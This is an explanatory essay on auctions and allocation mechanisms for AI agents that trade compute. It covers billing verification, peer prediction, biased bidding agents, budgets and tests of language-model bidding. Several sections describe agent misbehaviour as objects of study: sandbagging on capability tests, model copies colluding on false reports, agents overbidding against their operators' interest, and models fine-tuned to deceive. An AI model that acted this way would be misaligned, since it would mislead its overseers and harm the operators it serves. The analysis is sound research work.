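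One option is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Such a proof takes far more computation than the answer itself, so recent systems check only samples. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 chunks and proves two fixed chunks plus three picked at random from the other 161. A provider that falsifies one of those 161 has a 3 in 161 chance of being caught, so by the rule above, the penalty would have to be at least 54 times what the provider gains. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) samples whole requests instead. In its example, a provider cheats on a tenth of requests, and a check has only a 1 percent chance of exposing a dishonest answer. An auditor then needs about 3,000 checks to catch the provider with 95 percent probability, which is tiny for a service that answers billions of requests. The method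 slowed the service by about 1 percent, and it works only if the provider can't tell the auditor's requests from ordinary ones.

Agents often buy computation through intermediaries, who can cheat too. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, describe a broker that bills one genuine call twice and leaves out another, so every receipt on the bill is valid. Their system, TokenProv, requires both parties to sign each handover between the customer's agent software, the broker and the provider, then matches the signatures to the bill. It rejected all 1,600 false bills in one test and added about 60 milliseconds of processing per request before the answer returned. But when the agent software, broker and provider all colluded to keep their records consistent, the audit accepted all 500 false records. Most of the tests relied on the provider's signed receipts, and the cryptographic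 proofs timed in the paper covered the billing arithmetic, not the model's computation.

Physical meters work independently of the provider's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a sensor around a GPU's power cable and trained a detector on the current drawn by permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows in which the operator was secretly training a model, even when the operator tried to disguise the training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This is strong evidence about the *kind* of work a GPU is doing, but it comes from a small set of workloads, and a bill depends on the amount of work.

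*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests measuring compute use with an electricity meter on each server, sealed and watched by cameras. Such a meter shows how long the chips ran, but not whether all of that time was necessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a job that nominally takes 10²⁵ operations may really take 1.5 × 10²⁵. A platform that reimburses chip-hours would pay for the repetition, and couldn't easily tell whether it was an efficient choice or a way to pad the bill.

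Usage is also only part of a supplier's cost, which includes what it could have earned from jobs it turned away. A supplier might claim that its GPUs were nearly full when they were idle. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending a GPU large matrix multiplications and timing the answers, which would show how much of its capacity is free. But no meter can measure what a delay would have cost a buyer that won its slot. The platform can see what the online shop sold between nine and ten, but not what it would have sold with slower replies.

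### Evidence that agents can withhold but not forge

An agent may still be able to prove something about its delay cost. The forecaster from the nine o'clock example could show the invitation to its noon meeting. This evidence is one-sided, because the forecaster can hide its invitation but the photo sorter can't produce one.

Evidence that agents can withhold is most useful where payments do little to deter exaggeration. If the platform gives the slot to the most urgent job and charges nothing, agents want to exaggerate their urgency, and requiring evidence stops them. Such evidence does little to reduce the rent in Myerson's auction. When the platform sets prices to raise revenue, agents want to understate their urgency, and they can do so by withholding the evidence. A low-cost supplier could likewise prove its cost by completing a test job, but it can withhold that proof, and it earns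 its rent by pretending its cost is high.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a general theory of agents with such evidence. An agent's type in this model has four parts: the actions it can take, its preferences over outcomes, its beliefs about the world, and the information it will receive before it acts. The platform knows none of these. A *verification order* ranks type *t* at least as high as type *s* if *t* can pass every test that *s* can pass, in which case an agent of type *t* can report that it is type *s*. An agent can therefore hide a capability by deliberately failing a test, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its ability.

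They prove a version of the revelation principle for this setting. The platform can restrict itself to mechanisms in which the agent reports its type, receives a recommended plan, and does best by reporting honestly and then following the plan. The ordinary argument relies on the fact that any lie to the direct mechanism was already available in the original one. In this setting, that is true only if an agent that can pass for type *s* could also have sent every message that *s* could. The proof therefore needs an extra step, which uses the verification order to guarantee this condition.

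The mechanism also has to prevent an agent from combining a false report with a later action. An agent might pretend to be weak to get lenient treatment, then use its full strength to do something that the plan for a weak agent didn't cover. The two steps together might be profitable even if neither is profitable alone.

Some plans give agents a reason to misreport their type, whatever rewards the platform offers. Suppose a platform has a large job and a small one. Before any rewards, a type-1 agent gets a payoff of 5 from the large job and 3 from the small one, and a type-2 agent gets 4 and 1. The platform wants type 1 to do the large job and type 2 to do the small one. To stop type 1 from claiming to be type 2, the small job's reward can exceed the large job's by at most 2. To stop type 2 from claiming to be type 1, it must exceed it by at least 3. No rewards satisfy both conditions, because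 swapping the jobs would raise the two types' total payoff from 5 + 1 = 6 to 3 + 4 = 7.

In general, rewards can support a plan only if no chain of swaps would raise the total payoff of the types involved, a condition economists call cyclical monotonicity. It replaces the requirement that a higher report never lowers the chance of winning, which makes sense only when types are single numbers. Evidence relaxes the condition because a chain counts only if each type can pass for the next. If type 2 can't pass the test for the large job, it can't swap, and the platform can implement the plan by keeping the small job's extra reward at 2 or less.

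Bergemann and colleagues call their condition *nested* cyclical monotonicity because it applies at two levels. An agent may learn something after it reports, such as how congested the network is, and then choose what to do. For each report, the rewards must make the agent choose the planned action after each piece of news. The condition must then hold again between reports, assuming that an agent that lied about its type will then do whatever suits it best. A computer can quickly check both levels for a given plan and a finite list of types, but finding the best plan can be much harder.

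### When tests of capability help

Bergemann and colleagues apply the theory to *sandbagging*, in which an agent underperforms on purpose in a test. In a compute version of their example, a job needs an amount *θ* of capacity, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent learns *θ* before acting, but the platform never learns it. The platform wants the agent to take *θ*, but the agent would like *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. An agent of capability *c* can't use more than *c*. The platform tests the agent and then caps how much it may take, without charging for it.

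A low cap prevents waste but leaves the largest jobs with less than they need. If the platform knew *c* and *b*, the best cap would be the lower of *c* and 1 − *b*. The table applies this rule to the two straight-line relationships between capability and bias that Bergemann and colleagues plot.

| | Weaker agent (*c* = 0.75) | Stronger agent (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with capability | Bias 0.2, cap 0.75 | Bias 0.1, cap 0.90 |
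| Bias rises with capability | Bias 0.2, cap 0.75 | Bias 0.3, cap 0.70 |

When bias falls with capability, the test lets the platform do as well as if it had known both agents' types from the start. The stronger agent wants the higher cap, so it shows its full ability, which the weaker agent can't imitate.

When bias rises with capability, the platform wants to restrict the stronger agent more, but that agent can get the cap of 0.75 by holding its test score down to 0.75. Any cap that falls as the score rises gives agents a reason to score lower, so the platform can do no better than to skip the test and set one cap for everyone. If capabilities between 0.5 and 1 are equally likely, the best common cap is about 0.75. When bias rises and then falls with capability, the platform irons the caps much as Myerson irons virtual values, and agents in the middle range share one cap.

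To use this result, a platform must already know whether its more capable agents are also more biased, which test scores alone can't show. The result also covers only upper limits on what an agent may take. A platform that could observe *θ* afterwards, even roughly, could punish waste directly and would have less need to infer bias from capability.

### Comparing agents with one another

If two agents' types are related, each agent's report contains information about the other's. In Myerson's example with values of 10 and 100, the seller uses this information to take the bidders' whole profit through a side bet. In 1988 Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that this method works very generally. A bidder's own type affects what it believes about the others. A busy shop, for example, expects other shops to be busy. If no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs,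 the platform can attach a bet to each report that is worth zero on average to a bidder of that type and loses money on average for any other type. It can then enlarge the bets until no lie is profitable, and charge each bidder almost everything the slot is worth to it.

Copies of one AI model may fit this assumption better than human bidders do. They read a job description with the same weights, so if one copy judges a job to be expensive, the others probably will too. The platform can estimate how often they agree from past records or by running copies itself. Their operators' circumstances may still be unrelated, so comparing the agents won't reveal that one operator pays twice as much for electricity as another.

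*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which two agents label pictures as cats or tigers. The example also works, with the same numbers, for two agents that inspect a job and report whether it will be cheap or expensive. Half of all jobs are cheap and half are expensive, each agent judges correctly 90 percent of the time, and inspecting a job costs an agent 0.1. The platform never learns the right answer.

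Both agents are right with probability 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.01, so their judgements agree with probability 0.82. The platform pays each agent 5/32 if the reports match and charges it 5/32 if they don't. If the other agent is honest, an agent can expect the following:

| Strategy | Average reward | After the cost of inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and report honestly | (0.82 − 0.18) × 5/32 = 0.1 | 0 |
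| Guess without inspecting | (0.5 − 0.5) × 5/32 = 0 | 0 |
| Inspect and report the opposite | (0.18 − 0.82) × 5/32 = −0.1 | −0.2 |

The platform gets honest reports and pays only for the inspections. An agent does equally well by guessing or reporting honestly, so in practice the platform would pay slightly more to make honesty the better choice. This method is called peer prediction or peer scoring.

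The reward of 5/32 is right only if the platform knows how accurate the agents are. If they are right 80 percent of the time instead of 90, they agree with probability 0.68, and an honest agent earns 0.056 on average. That is less than the 0.1 it costs to inspect, so agents will guess or refuse to take part. A reward of 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement works for any accuracy above about 66 percent, but at 90 percent accuracy it pays an average of 0.64, over six times the cost of inspecting. If the platform is sure only that accuracy is at least 80 percent, it needs a reward of 0.28, which pays 0.18 on average when accuracy is 90 percent.

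Han and colleagues show how a platform can start with generous rewards and reduce them as it learns how often the agents agree. It first needs some jobs whose true answers it can find out. After that, the total overpayment grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, and no other method can do better in the worst case. They assume agents care only about the current round. An agent that plans ahead could disagree with its peers early on to make the task look harder and keep the rewards high, just as a bidder can lower its own reserve.

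The bets can also become very large. Suppose an agent whose job is cheap thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its peer's job is expensive, and an agent whose job is expensive thinks the chance is 51 percent. To deter a lie worth $1, the platform can require any agent that reports "expensive" to take a bet that pays $99 if the peer also reports "expensive" and loses $101 if it doesn't. An honest agent gains $1 on average and a liar loses $1, but either may lose $101 on a single job. Few operators would accept this, and Ball and Pekkarinen call such mechanisms "unrealistic".

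Bergemann and colleagues prove a stronger result than Crémer and McLean's. If every type has different beliefs about the other agents, peer scoring can make agents follow any plan they can carry out. The result assumes that rewards are free and unlimited. That may be reasonable when a developer trains a model, since the reward is just a number, but in an auction the rewards are the operators' money. The platform must also know exactly what each type believes about the other agents, and a model update could suddenly change those beliefs.

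The most serious objection when the agents are copies of one model is that they can agree on a false report. In the example with rewards of 5/32, suppose both agents always report "expensive" without looking. Their reports always match, so each earns 0.156 for no work. Neither can gain by changing its report alone, so this is an equilibrium, and both prefer it to honest reporting, which only breaks even. People would have to arrange such a scheme or reach it by chance, but two copies with the same instructions may give the same answer without communicating.

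Han and colleagues mention a remedy by Victor Shnayder and others, under which no equilibrium pays the agents more than honesty does. Such schemes reward two agents for agreeing about the same job, and subtract a charge if their reports on *different* jobs also agree. Two agents that always report "expensive" then earn nothing. But the charge doesn't deter agents from sharing a rule that gives different reports for different jobs. If every copy calls a job expensive whenever its description is long, the reports agree on each job and differ between jobs, as honest reports would.

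Peer scoring with language models has some experimental support. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Qiu and others (2026) fine-tuned models to deceive and then retrained them on answers ranked by peer scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. A platform that relies on copies of one model should still meter a random sample of jobs, or have an unrelated model inspect them, because comparing the copies can't reveal a mistake or lie that they all share.

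## Handling agents whose objectives differ from their operators'

An agent can know its costs, report honestly and still bid badly for the firm it represents. Incentive compatibility gives a bidder reason to reveal whatever it is trying to maximize. Myerson's bidders maximize profit, but an AI agent may also pursue things worth nothing to its operator, such as winning.

### A bidder that likes to win

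Suppose an agent values every slot at 0.3 more than its operator does. In a second-price auction, its best strategy is to bid 0.3 above the operator's value. If the slot is worth 0.5 to the operator, the agent bids 0.8, beats a rival's bid of 0.6 and pays 0.6. The agent gains 0.2 by its own measure, and the operator loses 0.1.

The platform sees only the bids. If operators' values are uniform on [0,1], the bids are uniform between 0.3 and 1.3. The virtual value of a bid *b* is then 2*b* − 1.3, so Myerson's formula raises the reserve from 0.5 to 0.65. With two such agents, the averages change as follows:

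| | Agents that maximize profit | Agents that add 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Platform's revenue | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Each operator's profit | 0.083 | −0.012 |

The auction is still individually rational for the agents, but their operators would do better to stay out.

A small private benefit is enough to cause this if the agent cares little about profit. *Selling to a principal and a budget-constrained agent* (Mishra and Paramahamsa, 2022) considers a manager who receives a share *a* of the firm's profit and a personal benefit *d* from winning. The manager acts as if the item were worth *d*/*a* more than it is. With a 10 percent share, a benefit of 0.03 has the same effect as the 0.3 above.

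An agent that counts money at half weight bids twice its operator's value. If both agents do this in an auction without a reserve, the price averages ⅔, which equals the winning operator's average value for the slot, so the operators earn nothing on average. An agent that ignores money reports whatever number gives it the best chance of winning. No payment rule can change that, because the price doesn't affect its payoff. The platform can make such an agent report honestly only by giving it the same chance of winning whatever it reports.

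The same bias makes suppliers bid too low. An agent that adds 0.3 for winning would offer to do a job for 0.2 when its operator's cost is 0.5. If the next-lowest offer is 0.4, the agent wins the job and is paid that amount, so the operator loses 0.1.

It isn't clear how common such biases are in current models. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), 30 percent of Claude's bidding plans called for bids above value, though Claude may have misunderstood the rules rather than favoured winning. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), three models spent more on tasks they could solve with cheap evidence when they had a bigger budget. But on tasks that needed expensive research, GPT-5.4 rarely paid for it even when it could afford to. An operator therefore can't assume that its agent will err towards overspending.

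### Why operators may lie to their own agents

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows what the slot is worth to its operator. In practice, the operator has to tell the agent this value, and may gain by misreporting it even if the agent is perfectly loyal.

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two operators who each give a learning agent a value and leave it to bid in a long series of auctions. The agents use the multiplicative weights algorithm, which keeps a weight for every possible bid, increases the weights of bids that would have done well in past rounds, and picks each bid with probability proportional to its weight.

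Suppose the agents receive values of 1 and 0.5 and bid in second-price auctions. The first agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every time. The second agent then earns nothing whatever it bids, so it stops learning and keeps bidding across the whole range from 0 to 0.5. The first agent pays the second agent's bid, which settles at an average of about 0.27, compared with 0.5 in the textbook auction.

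Suppose the first operator's true value is only 0.4. If it tells its agent the truth, it loses to the rival and earns nothing. If it declares 1, it wins every round and pays about 0.27, for an average profit of about 0.13, even though it values the slot less than the rival does. Declaring a still higher value lowers the price further, towards half the rival's declared value, because the agent then makes fewer low bids in the early rounds and the rival has less chance to learn that bidding high can win.

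First-price auctions reverse the result. The winner pays its own bid, so an agent with a value of 1 learns to bid just above 0.5, and its rival learns to bid close to 0.5. The operators therefore get the outcome of a textbook second-price auction, and honesty is their best strategy. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two bidders whose algorithms rarely choose bids that have done clearly worse in the past, if the pattern of bids settles down, as it did in their simulations with multiplicative weights.

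The choice between the two formats is less clear with more than one slot. Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated a first-price auction of two advertising slots, one worth half as much as the other, between operators with equal values. In the equilibrium they found, one operator declares as high a value as possible and the other declares 54 percent of its true value. The platform receives 11 percent of the total value and the operators keep the rest. If both operators declared their true values, the platform would receive 31 percent.

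These results depend on how the agents learn. According to Kolumbus and Nisan, earlier work found that agents settle on honest bids in second-price auctions if they all first bid at random for a long period. A platform that supplies the agents could build in such a period. In the model, each operator's value also stays the same in every round. If values changed, or many agents took part, an agent that usually loses would occasionally win and keep learning, so the gain from lying should be smaller.

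The operator gains in these examples because its false report changes how the *other* agent behaves. The same can happen outside auctions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms whose agents decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each firm's cost per unit is ½.

| Costs the firms tell their agents | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
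|---|---|---|
| Both say ½ | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| First says ⅜, second says ½ | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Both say ⅖ | 0.020 | 0.020 |

A firm that understates its cost to its agent makes the agent produce more, and the other firm's agent responds by producing less. When both firms do this, each earns less than if both had been honest. The same could happen to two cloud providers that use learning agents to decide how many GPU-hours to sell.

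### Budgets given to automated bidders

Most online advertisers give their bidding software a total budget or a target cost per sale, rather than a value for each advertisement. The software, called an autobidder, tries to get as much value as it can within that limit. An operator might give the same kind of instruction to an agent that buys processor time.

Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, call an auction autobidding incentive compatible if an advertiser does best by reporting its limit honestly. Neither first-price nor second-price auctions meet this condition.

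| | Ad 1 | Ad 2 | Ad 3 | Ad 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to first advertiser | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to second advertiser | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Each autobidder multiplies all its values by one factor. If the first advertiser reports its true budget of 20, the factors can settle at 0.7 and 0.91. The advertiser then wins ads 1 and 2, worth a total of 42.1, and pays 19.11. If it reports a budget of only 10, it wins ads 1, 2 and 3, worth a total of 72.1, and pays 10.

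A smaller budget buys more because of how the second autobidder responds. In the new equilibrium, the first autobidder bids its full values, so ads 3 and 4 together would cost the second autobidder 50, just over its budget. The second autobidder therefore buys only ad 4 and bids about a fifth of its values, which makes the other three ads cheap. This equilibrium also exists when the first advertiser reports 20, but so does the worse one, which reporting 10 rules out.

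Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every auction that is truthful for ordinary profit-maximizing bidders, treats bidders alike, and gives the same allocation when all bids are multiplied by the same number. First-price auctions avoid the problem if autobidders must multiply all their values by one factor. But bidding this way isn't optimal in a first-price auction, and an advertiser might gain by splitting its campaign into several with different limits. Advertisers have less reason to lie when competition is intense for every ad.

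Whether an advertiser gains by lying also depends on which equilibrium it expects. In the example, reporting 10 improves its worst outcome but not its best. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, define one kind of honesty for advertisers that expect the worst equilibrium and another for those that expect the best. They prove that second-price auctions satisfy both when advertisers set a target cost per sale and autobidders can use a different factor for each ad. This guarantee is weaker than honesty in every equilibrium, but it would be enough for an operator that always expects the worst equilibrium or always expects the best.

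### Within-range regret

An operator can also correct for an agent's bias by misreporting what a slot is worth. Suppose the agent that adds 0.3 relies on its operator's report of the slot's value, and the rival's bid is uniform on [0,1]. If the slot is worth 0.5 and the operator reports 0.5, the agent bids 0.8 and the operator earns 0.08 on average. If the operator reports 0.2 instead, the agent bids 0.5 and the operator earns 0.125 on average.

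Dube calls this difference, 0.045, the agent's within-range regret. It is the operator's payoff from the best bid that any report could produce, minus its payoff from the bid that an honest report produces. Ordinary regret compares the honest result with the best of all possible bids. If the slot is worth 0.2, the operator's best bid is 0.2, but this agent never bids less than 0.3. The ordinary regret is still 0.045, while the within-range regret is 0.04.

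Dube's first theorem is that the most an operator can gain by misreporting to its agent equals the within-range regret. This is almost a restatement of the definition, because an operator that chooses a report is choosing among the bids its agent would make. Dube acknowledges that the identity "generalizes and renames" Kolumbus and Nisan's reversal between first-price and second-price auctions. The theorem also treats the other agents as fixed, whereas the operator in Kolumbus and Nisan's example gains because the other agent changes its bids. Covering that case requires treating the whole series of auctions as a single action.

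The definition usefully separates two faults that are easy to confuse. An agent that bids 0.1 whatever its operator says has no within-range regret, because lying to it doesn't change its bid, but it is almost useless. An operator should look for an agent with low regret of both kinds. Dube found that within-range regret was smaller than ordinary regret 58 percent of the time in 60,000 randomly generated games.

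Dube then considers constraints on agents, such as a limit on bids, and shows that no constraint can have all three of these properties:

- It is *binding*: an honest report no longer produces the operator's best bid.
- It is *truthful*: the operator can't gain by misreporting.
- It is *capability-preserving*: some report still produces the best bid.

The proof is short. If there is a single best bid and some report still produces it, an honest operator does as well as possible only if its own report produces that bid. The constraint is then not binding.

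Suppose an agent bids in a first-price auction in which the operator's best bid is half its value, and a rule limits each bid to 40 percent of the value the operator reports. An operator with a value of $100 gets a $40 bid if it reports honestly, but gets the $50 bid it wants if it reports $125. Operators who understand the rule will therefore inflate their reports by a factor of 1.25 and bid as they would have without it. A fixed limit of $40 gives the operator no reason to exaggerate, because no report can raise the bid above $40, but it also prevents the operator from making its best bid of $50.

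In July 2026, Dube had 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI each bid for a client in a first-price auction against a rival whose bid was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300. Dube did not tell the models that software would cut the part of every bid above 40 by 60 percent. When the client truthfully reported a value of 200, most models bid 100, which the software cut to 64. The client could raise the final bid to about 100 by reporting a value of 375 instead, which increased its expected profit from 29.0 to 33.3.

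With every model, clients could gain by inflating their reports, by 2.2 to 5.8 on average. But the experiment is weak evidence about how the models differ, because 17 of the 25 followed the same rule of bidding half the reported value up to the rival's maximum. Their identical scores follow from that rule and the cap. The weaker models scored lower because they bid less accurately, not because they were more loyal. Dube suggests that the three-way conflict also applies to safety constraints in language models, but the experiment used a cap that Dube imposed and did not measure any model's own safety training.

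The more useful tests compared ways of applying a constraint. In one, five models chose from a short list of permitted bids that included the best one. After an honest report, four chose the best bid, so their clients had no reason to lie, but GPT-4o chose a higher one. Dube also told the same five models the formula for the cap and let them allow for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 did so almost perfectly, but the other three overcorrected and left their clients with more to gain from misreporting than before. With a fixed cap of 40, all 25 models gave clients reason to be honest, at a cost of 43 percent of the best possible profit. An operator that wants to restrict its agent should therefore limit which bids the agent can choose from, and avoid limits that depend on a reported value.

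### Caps and budgets

A fixed cap on bids is often the best protection an operator has against an agent that overvalues winning. *Optimally constraining a bidder using a simple budget* (Burkett, 2016) models an agent that learns what the item is worth and an operator that knows only the distribution of possible values. The operator can choose from a wide range of contracts, including ones that pay the agent for bidding less. If the agent's bias doesn't change too abruptly with the item's value, none does better than a fixed cap. The best cap equals the item's average value to the operator in the cases where the cap binds.

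For the agent that adds 0.3, the cap is 0.7. It binds when the operator's value is above 0.4, and values between 0.4 and 1 average 0.7. For the agent that counts money at half weight, the cap is ⅔. Against a rival whose bids are uniform on [0,1], the caps have these effects on the operator's average profit, which would be 0.167 with a loyal agent:

| Agent | No cap | Best cap |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.3 for winning | 0.131 | 0.140 |
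| Counts money at half weight | 0.125 | 0.148 |

The cap recovers only a quarter of the loss from the first agent, which overbids just as much on low-value jobs that the cap doesn't affect. It recovers more than half of the loss from the second agent, which overbids most when the value is high. In the opening example, where the slot is worth 0.5 and the rival bids 0.6, the agent would bid 0.7 and the operator would still lose 0.1.

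Myerson's theory still applies with Burkett's caps. Because the operators choose the caps themselves, the platform can treat each capped bid as the bidder's type and calculate virtual values from the distribution of capped bids. In *Endogenous budget constraints in auctions* (2015), Burkett found that when budgets are chosen this way, first-price and second-price auctions give broadly the same results as they do without budgets. If outside circumstances fix the budgets instead, a platform can earn more by switching from a second-price to a first-price auction, and the optimal auction can become complicated.

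For an agent that ignores money, a total budget works better than a cap on each bid. With only a cap, the agent would bid the full amount every time, whereas a monthly budget makes it choose between slots. In a long series of second-price auctions, the agent gets the most value from its budget by bidding a fixed multiple of each slot's value. If the operator sets the budget to what a loyal agent would spend, this multiple is 1, so the agent bids as a loyal one would. In the example with one uniform rival, that budget is ⅙ per auction. The same budget also corrects the agent that counts money at half weight, but not the one that adds 0.3, which will still overvalue low-value jobs relative to high-value ones. The operator also has to forecast prices, and may have a reason to misstate its budget, as the first advertiser did.

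A seller that knows an agent's spending limit can design offers around it. Mishra and Paramahamsa study an agent that can spend up to a limit by itself but needs its operator's approval to spend more. Suppose an hour of processor time is worth 0.6 to the agent and 0.45 to the operator, and the agent's limit is 0.4. If the seller asks 0.5 for the hour, the operator refuses. But the seller can also offer 80 percent of the hour for 0.4, which the agent accepts without asking because that share is worth 0.48 to it. The share is worth only 0.36 to the operator. A limit on the price per hour, in addition to the limit on the total, would have prevented this.

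Agents themselves may reveal their budgets. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language models negotiated purchases for users, and many buyer agents readily revealed their budget although they were instructed not to unless strictly necessary. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-7B accepted deals above the budget in over 10 percent of cases, while stronger models of the time generally stayed within it. An operator doesn't have to rely on the agent to stay within budget, since the payment system can reject any bid over the limit.

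### Charging the operator and retraining the agent

Charging the operator for its agent's purchases doesn't change the agent's objective, but it gives the operator a reason to cap, retrain or replace the agent. The platform has the opposite incentive, because the agents' preference for winning raised its revenue from 0.42 to 0.66 in the first table. An operator should therefore be cautious about using a bidding agent supplied by the platform, although many advertisers use one. According to Dube, certifying that an agent serves its operator rather than the platform is an open problem.

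An operator can detect that its agent overbids only by comparing the price of each slot with what the slot was worth. A business can do this if its records let it estimate what delays cost, for example because it sometimes runs jobs late on purpose. If it only counts finished jobs, the agent that adds 0.3 will look better than one that shares the operator's objective.

The most direct remedy is to train the agent on the operator's profit, so that every dollar it spends lowers its reward. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives some evidence that this kind of training works. Agents whose rewards depended on their budgets completed more tasks within budget than agents trained only on task success, and the improvement carried over to budgets they had not seen in training. More capable models won't necessarily learn to manage a budget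 without such training. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could predict how much more of their budget a task would need, and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between this skill and general performance.

Training an agent to stay loyal under pressure from others seems harder. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 leading models that represented one person in dealings with others. Better prompts and further training made models less likely to leak information that could harm that person, but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. No method reduced both leaks and refusals of harmless requests. A bidding agent can avoid much of this problem if it communicates with the platform only through a form that accepts a number.

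How well profit works as a target also depends on how accurately the operator measures it. If the shop's records credit its agent with every sale made during a fast hour, including those that would have happened anyway, the agent will learn to overvalue fast hours. An agent that has learned to maximize its operator's profit over a year also has a reason to distort its bids to lower future reserve prices, as in Nedelec and colleagues' example. Those bids would serve the operator, but the platform could no longer treat them as truthful reports of value.

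### Allocating without payments

The platform needs another way to choose between agents if they ignore money or if it can't charge for its capacity. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024) points out that agents' reports of urgency contain almost no information when agents lose nothing by exaggerating.

Instead of charging money, the platform can make agents waste resources, for example by requiring each one to complete a useless calculation. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) studies such schemes and counts the wasted resources as a loss to society, because nobody receives them. This loss can exceed the gain from giving the slot to the agent that values it most. Suppose two agents have values uniform on [0,1], and the winner has to burn resources worth as much as the second-highest bid. The slot goes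 to the agent that values it more, which produces ⅔ on average, but the winner burns ⅓ on average. The remaining ⅓ is less than the ½ that a coin toss would produce.

An agent that ignores money still wants capacity, so the platform can make it give up capacity instead of money. For example, the platform could let each agent mark ten requests a month as urgent, which gives the agent a reason to save those marks for its most important jobs. This works only if the platform allocates slots repeatedly and the agent plans ahead. For a single allocation, *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (2025) describes Partial Allocation, a method that withholds part of the resource from agents as an artificial payment, and the withheld part goes to waste.

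Cloud platforms can also ask agents which resources they need rather than how much they value them. Under *dominant resource fairness*, each agent reports the proportions in which it uses resources such as processors and memory. For each agent, the platform finds the resource that the agent needs most relative to the platform's total supply. It then allocates resources so that every agent gets the same share of its own most-needed resource. No agent can gain by misreporting its proportions.

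*The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) measures how much less work gets done when the allocation rule must keep agents honest. In one example, three agents need processors and memory in the ratios 5:2, 5:1 and 1:5, measured as shares of the total supply. Dominant resource fairness lets each agent do 45 percent of the work it could do with the whole pool, for a total of 1.36. A platform that already knew the ratios could let them do 33, 51 and 76 percent, for a total of 1.61. That allocation would still be fair in that each agent does at least as well as it would with a third of everything, and none would prefer another's share.

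For two resources, Lou and Luo found a rule that gives agents no reason to lie and ensures that the best fair total is never more than 1 + 1/*n* times what the rule achieves with *n* agents. With 20 agents, the best fair total is therefore at most 5 percent higher. They also proved that with three or more resources, no such rule can give a similar guarantee if it must also give every agent at least as much as an equal split. In the worst case, a platform that allocates processors, memory and bandwidth under these conditions gets only a third of the best fair total, even if it randomizes.

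These comparisons treat a given share of one agent's work as equal to the same share of another's, so they leave out the value lost by ignoring urgency. In the nine o'clock example, a lottery among the three agents would produce $5.33 of value on average, 41 percent less than the $9 from an auction with loyal agents.

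## Testing whether the agents report truthfully

Vickrey proved that an honest bid in a second-price auction earns a bidder at least as much as any other bid. Only a test can show whether a particular agent bids honestly, because the proof is about a bidder that maximizes its payoff, while a language model produces whichever bid its training has made likely. That training may have included a lot of advice on haggling and very little on second-price auctions.

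Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two Llama models in the same auction. Three agents bid for one item under VCG prices, with values such as 40, 65 and 90. In 30 trials with each model, the agent with the highest value always won. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 for that agent every time. Llama 3.1 8B bid the true value only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

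A platform that checked only who won would have missed the difference, because the agents' values were too far apart for it to change the winner. If the second agent's value had been 80, the bid of 75 would have lost. Inexact bids also distort the records a platform uses to estimate its prior. An agent that always bids 88 percent of its value looks like one whose jobs are 12 percent less urgent.

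*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that if agents' preferences depend on their prompts, then for any payment rule, there is some choice of prompts under which honesty isn't a dominant strategy for at least one agent. The ordinary proof assumes that each bidder has one fixed value, so this result doesn't contradict it. If an agent values the same slot differently when the request is worded differently, it isn't clear which value would count as honest.

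### How to run a test

A platform or an operator can test an agent in five steps:

1. Assign the agent a value, drawn at random, and tell it to maximize its profit.
2. Run the auction with the rules, wording and software that the agent will meet in practice.
3. Record the gap between the bid and the value, both with its sign and without it.
4. Calculate the regret, which is how much more the agent could have earned with its best alternative bid.
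5. Change the wording, the stakes and the rivals, one at a time, and repeat.

The gap and the regret can differ widely. The table uses two cases from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), in which the highest rival bid is $7.

| Agent's value | Agent's bid | Profit | Best possible profit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $12 | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| $10 | $5 | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| $5 | $8 | −$2 | $0 | $2 |

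The $12 bid is dishonest but costs the agent nothing here, so a tester has to average the regret over many rival bids. An agent with a value of $30, facing two honest rivals whose values are uniform between $0 and $49, earns $3.75 on average by bidding honestly. Bidding $25 lowers that average by $0.28, and bidding $20 lowers it by $0.97. Small errors therefore cost the operator little, though the platform may still care about them if it uses the bids as data.

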